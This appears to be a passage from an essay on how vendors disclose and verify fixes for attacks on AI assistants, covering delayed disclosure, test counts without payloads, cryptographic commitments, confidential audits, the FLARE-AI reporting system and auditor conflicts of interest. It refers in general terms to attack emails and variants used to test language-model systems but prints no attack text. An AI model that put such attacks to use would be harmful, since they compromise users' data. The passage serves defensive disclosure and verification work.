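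No case has a published rate for the class of attack, though it may be to the vendors' credit that none of them claimed one. The gap in the last column is more serious. In several statements, vendors assured customers that nobody had exploited the flaw but gave them no way to judge the search for exploitation.

### Publishing less than everything

A vendor can publish the main facts at once and hold back technical detail. For an installed tool, the delay gives users time to update. For a hosted service, it needs to last only until the change has reached every server and the vendor has checked close variants. Vendors rarely mention that a long delay can prevent customers from checking whether they were attacked. If a customer's logs expire after 90 days and the vendor waits 90 days to describe what the attack looked like, the relevant logs will be gone. It makes more sense to release the signs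 of an attack promptly and withhold the working attack text, permanently if necessary.

Another option is to publish test counts without the attacks. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, similarly published its test protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what the researchers had removed. Affected companies and peer reviewers could get the full transcripts in confidence, and the companies could use them to test later versions for the same failures.

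Readers can't tell from a summary such as "0 of 300 attack emails succeeded" whether the attacks were any good, because 300 weak emails would give the same result. Someone outside the vendor therefore needs to see the restricted material and say publicly whether the tests were a serious attempt.

*Unvalidated Trust* also offers reviewers and affected companies a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the whole archive. Anyone who later receives the archive can recompute the code, and it won't match if even one character has changed. If the finder and the vendor both published such a code before the repair, neither could swap the original attack for an easier one without being detected. The code can't show that the tests were well designed or that the archive includes all of them.

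A confidential check by an auditor or coordinator, with a public result, gets closest to the evidence because the checker can see material that the vendor couldn't safely publish. The public has to trust the checker, so the checker should state what it saw, what it asked for and didn't get, and which of the four claims its findings support. Without those details, "An independent firm has verified our fix" is hardly better evidence than the vendor's own claim that a flaw is "fully mitigated".

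For a flaw that affects one product and leaks ordinary data, counts without payloads and a retest by the researcher who found the flaw are probably enough. A confidential check is worth the trouble when the assistant handles material such as medical records or the keys to widely used software, or when the vendor claims that nobody was harmed, because only someone with access to the logs can test that claim.

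### Proposals for outside verification

Longpre and others made the best-known proposals for outside testing of AI products in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith testers from legal action, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is their attempt to build part of that infrastructure.

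A standard report would give a later tester a baseline, including the version and how often the attack worked. But FLARE-AI's workflow ends when the report reaches its recipients, with no step for recording whether a repair worked. It lets finders download their report in machine-readable form without storing it on a server, so a finder could later publish it alongside the results of a re-test. Longpre and colleagues find "little evidence" that AI developers currently publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

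They also list objections to their own system. A collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, large companies could connect to the system more easily than small ones, and deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute. They answer the first objection by pointing out that FLARE-AI keeps no central store, though each recipient still has to protect its own copies. The last objection also matters for repairs, because a reporting form can't make a vendor fix something it doesn't consider a flaw.

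The mbgsec essay's objection to reporting individual prompts applies fully to a re-test that uses only the reported email, but less strongly to a test of a route.

Several proposals from 2026 deal more directly with verification. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) addresses the problem that AI tools can produce plausible vulnerability reports faster than software maintainers can check them. Its framework separates four jobs: validating the evidence, coordinating between organisations, making the human decisions and keeping a restricted-access audit record. It ties the evidence and the human approval to the same version of the case, so nobody can reuse an approval with different evidence. Applied to a fix, this would stop a vendor from using a successful test of its April patch as evidence for the version it shipped in May.

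Syed and Khan distinguish the integrity of an audit record from the truth of its contents. A record that nobody can alter may still describe a bad test. Their framework could show who approved a statement and on what evidence, but someone with the right skills would still have to judge the evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies' safety and security practices, with different levels of assurance and continuing checks. These audits cover the whole organisation, so a company could pass one even if a particular fix failed. Levels of assurance would still work well for individual fixes. An advisory could state whether the auditor read the vendor's test report, watched the tests or ran its own, so that customers could judge how much to rely on the result.

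An auditor hired by the vendor it examines has a reason to accept a narrow assignment and word its findings gently if it wants to be hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* devotes an appendix to the risks of these "auditee pays" arrangements and to possible alternatives. A coordinator such as CERT/CC avoids this conflict of interest but would need permission to see the vendor's logs. For a single fix, the simplest protection is to give the finder a say in what the auditor tests, since the finder knows which variants came closest to working and has the least reason to leave them out.
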